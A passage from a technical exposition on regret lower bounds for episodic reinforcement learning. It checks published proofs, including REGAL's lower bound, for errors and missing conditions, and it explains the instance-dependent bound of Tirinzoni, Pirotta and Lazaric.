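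Wang, Ji and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Each of their transition tables contains probabilities of 0 and 1, but the adversary draws a new table for every episode, so no sequence of states rules out any hidden policy.

The gap has to stay in the range where the formulas hold. In the tree example with 640 triples, the best gap is about 0.354√(640/K). With K = 300 episodes, the gap is 0.516, which would make the probability of reaching the good state 1.016. The theorem's condition on K excludes such cases.

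### Checking that the losses add up

A useful test is to compare the bound, at the smallest number of episodes or steps the theorem allows, with the largest possible loss. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012; first published in 2009) states that regret on some MDP with one-way diameter D is at least $c_0D\sqrt{SAT}$ for every T > SA. If T is just above SA, the bound is about $c_0DT$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret never exceeds T, and the statement is false whenever D is larger than $1/c_0$.

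The proof sketch shows where the excess comes from. In a two-state chain, every action leaves the zero-reward state with probability α = 1/D. In the rewarding state, ordinary actions return to the zero-reward state with probability δ, while one good action does so with probability δ − ε.

1. Missing the good action costs at least ε/(4α) per step in long-run average reward.
2. Finding it among about SA candidates takes cSAδ/ε² tries, for some constant c.
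3. Multiplying the two gives a regret of cSAδ/(4αε), which grows as ε shrinks.
4. Bartlett and Tewari set δ = α² and ε = δ√(SA/T), and obtain (c/4)·D√(SAT).

With these choices, step 2 uses cT/δ = cD²T tries, but the learner has only T steps. For D = 100, the sketch adds up losses over 10,000·c times as many steps as the learner has. Adding up the same loss over T steps gives √(SAT)/(4D), which shrinks as D grows. If ε is instead the smallest value for which the tries fit into T steps, the total is √(cδSAT)/(4α). This is largest when δ = α, where it is of order √(DSAT).

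Osband and Van Roy reach that rate by the standard proof when they replace the sketch with an explicit argument. They conclude that the published theorem should count as a conjecture, and they suspect it is false.

The theorem also fixes the MDP before the number of steps T, as Jin and colleagues' theorem does, but the sketch sets ε according to T.

The total loss also may not equal the sum of the losses from the individual choices when one choice makes the others irrelevant, as in the single-change and dead-state families. Computing the true loss of a learner that gets every choice wrong tests a claimed sum, because this loss must be at least as large as the sum in the proof.

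### Checking the last lines

Once the family is sound, most remaining errors are in the counts and in the final choice of the gap.

In a single-change proof, the expected visits in the KL formula must be those under the reference. If the proof uses each instance's own visits instead, the factor A (or n) disappears from the bound. A small slip in counting visits can also change the KL a lot. In Osband and Van Roy's proof of the bandit bound, the line for the KL has a misprint. It adds up the probabilities that the learner does not pull the special arm, when it should add up the probabilities that it does. For ten arms, the printed line would make the KL nine times as large as the lemma states, though the lemma itself is correct.

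It also pays to redo the maximisation over the gap by hand. In the regret proof of Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, the average regret over the n instances is at least

$$mK\,\varepsilon\left(b-\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2K}{n}}\right),\qquad b=1-\frac1n.$$

This is a parabola in ε with zeros at ε = 0 and ε = b√(n/(2K)), so its maximum is halfway between them. There, ε is proportional to b and the bracket equals b/2, so the bound contains b². The preprint gives the correct gap but prints b only once in the bound. The published version, in the proceedings of the 2021 conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory, is the one to consult before quoting that line. The theorem's constant still holds after the correction, and for n = 640 the missing factor changes the bound by less than 0.2%.

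Finally, the statement has to list its conditions on S, A, H and K. The bandit theorem of Osband and Van Roy gives a lower bound of √(AT)/24 on regret, with no condition on T. With a million arms and 100 rounds the bound is 417, but regret cannot exceed 100. The cause is again the gap, which the proof would set to about 18 when it can be at most 1. The theorem also needs A ≥ 2, because regret is zero with one arm. Neither omission matters for the rest of their paper, which concerns long runs, but a reader who copies the theorem into a proof with very many actions would get a false result. Conditions on the horizon, such as the one that lets the tree fit into an episode, are just as easy to leave out.

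### What the worst case leaves open

Even a correct minimax bound concerns an MDP whose gap shrinks as the number of episodes grows, so it does not determine how fast a learner improves on a fixed MDP.

Instance-dependent bounds address that question. They cannot hold for every algorithm, since an algorithm that always plays the optimal policy of the MDP in question has no regret there. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, therefore consider only algorithms whose regret on every MDP in a class grows no faster than $K^\alpha$, for some α below 1. They also assume that all optimal policies visit the states equally often. For such an algorithm, the regret on a given MDP M is asymptotically at least v(M)·log K, where v(M) is the solution of a planning problem. The problem is to choose numbers of visits $\eta_h(s,a)$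 that minimise the total loss,

$$\sum_{h,s,a}\eta_h(s,a)\cdot\text{gap}_h(s,a),$$

under two conditions.

- The visits must be informative enough to rule out every alternative M′, which means that $\sum\eta_h(s,a)\,\mathrm{KL}_{h,s,a}(M,M')$ is at least 1 − α. An alternative is an MDP that has no optimal policy in common with M but looks exactly like M wherever M's optimal policies go. Other MDPs need no special effort, because a learner that plays well sees the difference anyway.
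- Some mixture of policies must be able to produce these visits. Without this condition the learner could inspect a remote state without paying for the journey, and the bound would be too small.

The fixed-gap and worst-case bounds can be far apart for the tree MDP with 640 triples. If the gap stays at 0.05 as K grows, each of the 639 ordinary triples has an alternative MDP in which it is slightly better than the hidden triple. Ruling out that alternative takes about log K/0.005 visits to the triple, and each visit loses 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 in reward. A learner with logarithmic regret on every MDP therefore has regret that grows at least like 108,000·log K. At 10¹² episodes this is about 3 million, and a learner that knows the layout and treats the triples as arms of a bandit can come close to it. The worst-case bound for the same number of episodes is about 76 million, on an MDP with a gap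 of about 0.000009.

At K = 1 million episodes, the logarithmic formula gives a regret of 1.5 million, more than the 850,000 a learner would lose by never taking the hidden triple. The formula is asymptotic and does not apply at this K, whereas the minimax bound holds at every K its conditions allow.

Earlier instance-dependent results for episodic MDPs involved the gaps of the MDP but held only for specially built examples. In an example by Xu and co-authors, every learner of the kind considered here has regret of order SA log K divided by the smallest gap, which can be exponentially larger in S than the sum of the inverse gaps. Tirinzoni and colleagues recover such examples from their planning problem. They also find simple MDPs where the bound is much smaller and does not depend on the smallest gap. An algorithm that plans optimistically attains this smaller bound up to factors polynomial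 in H.
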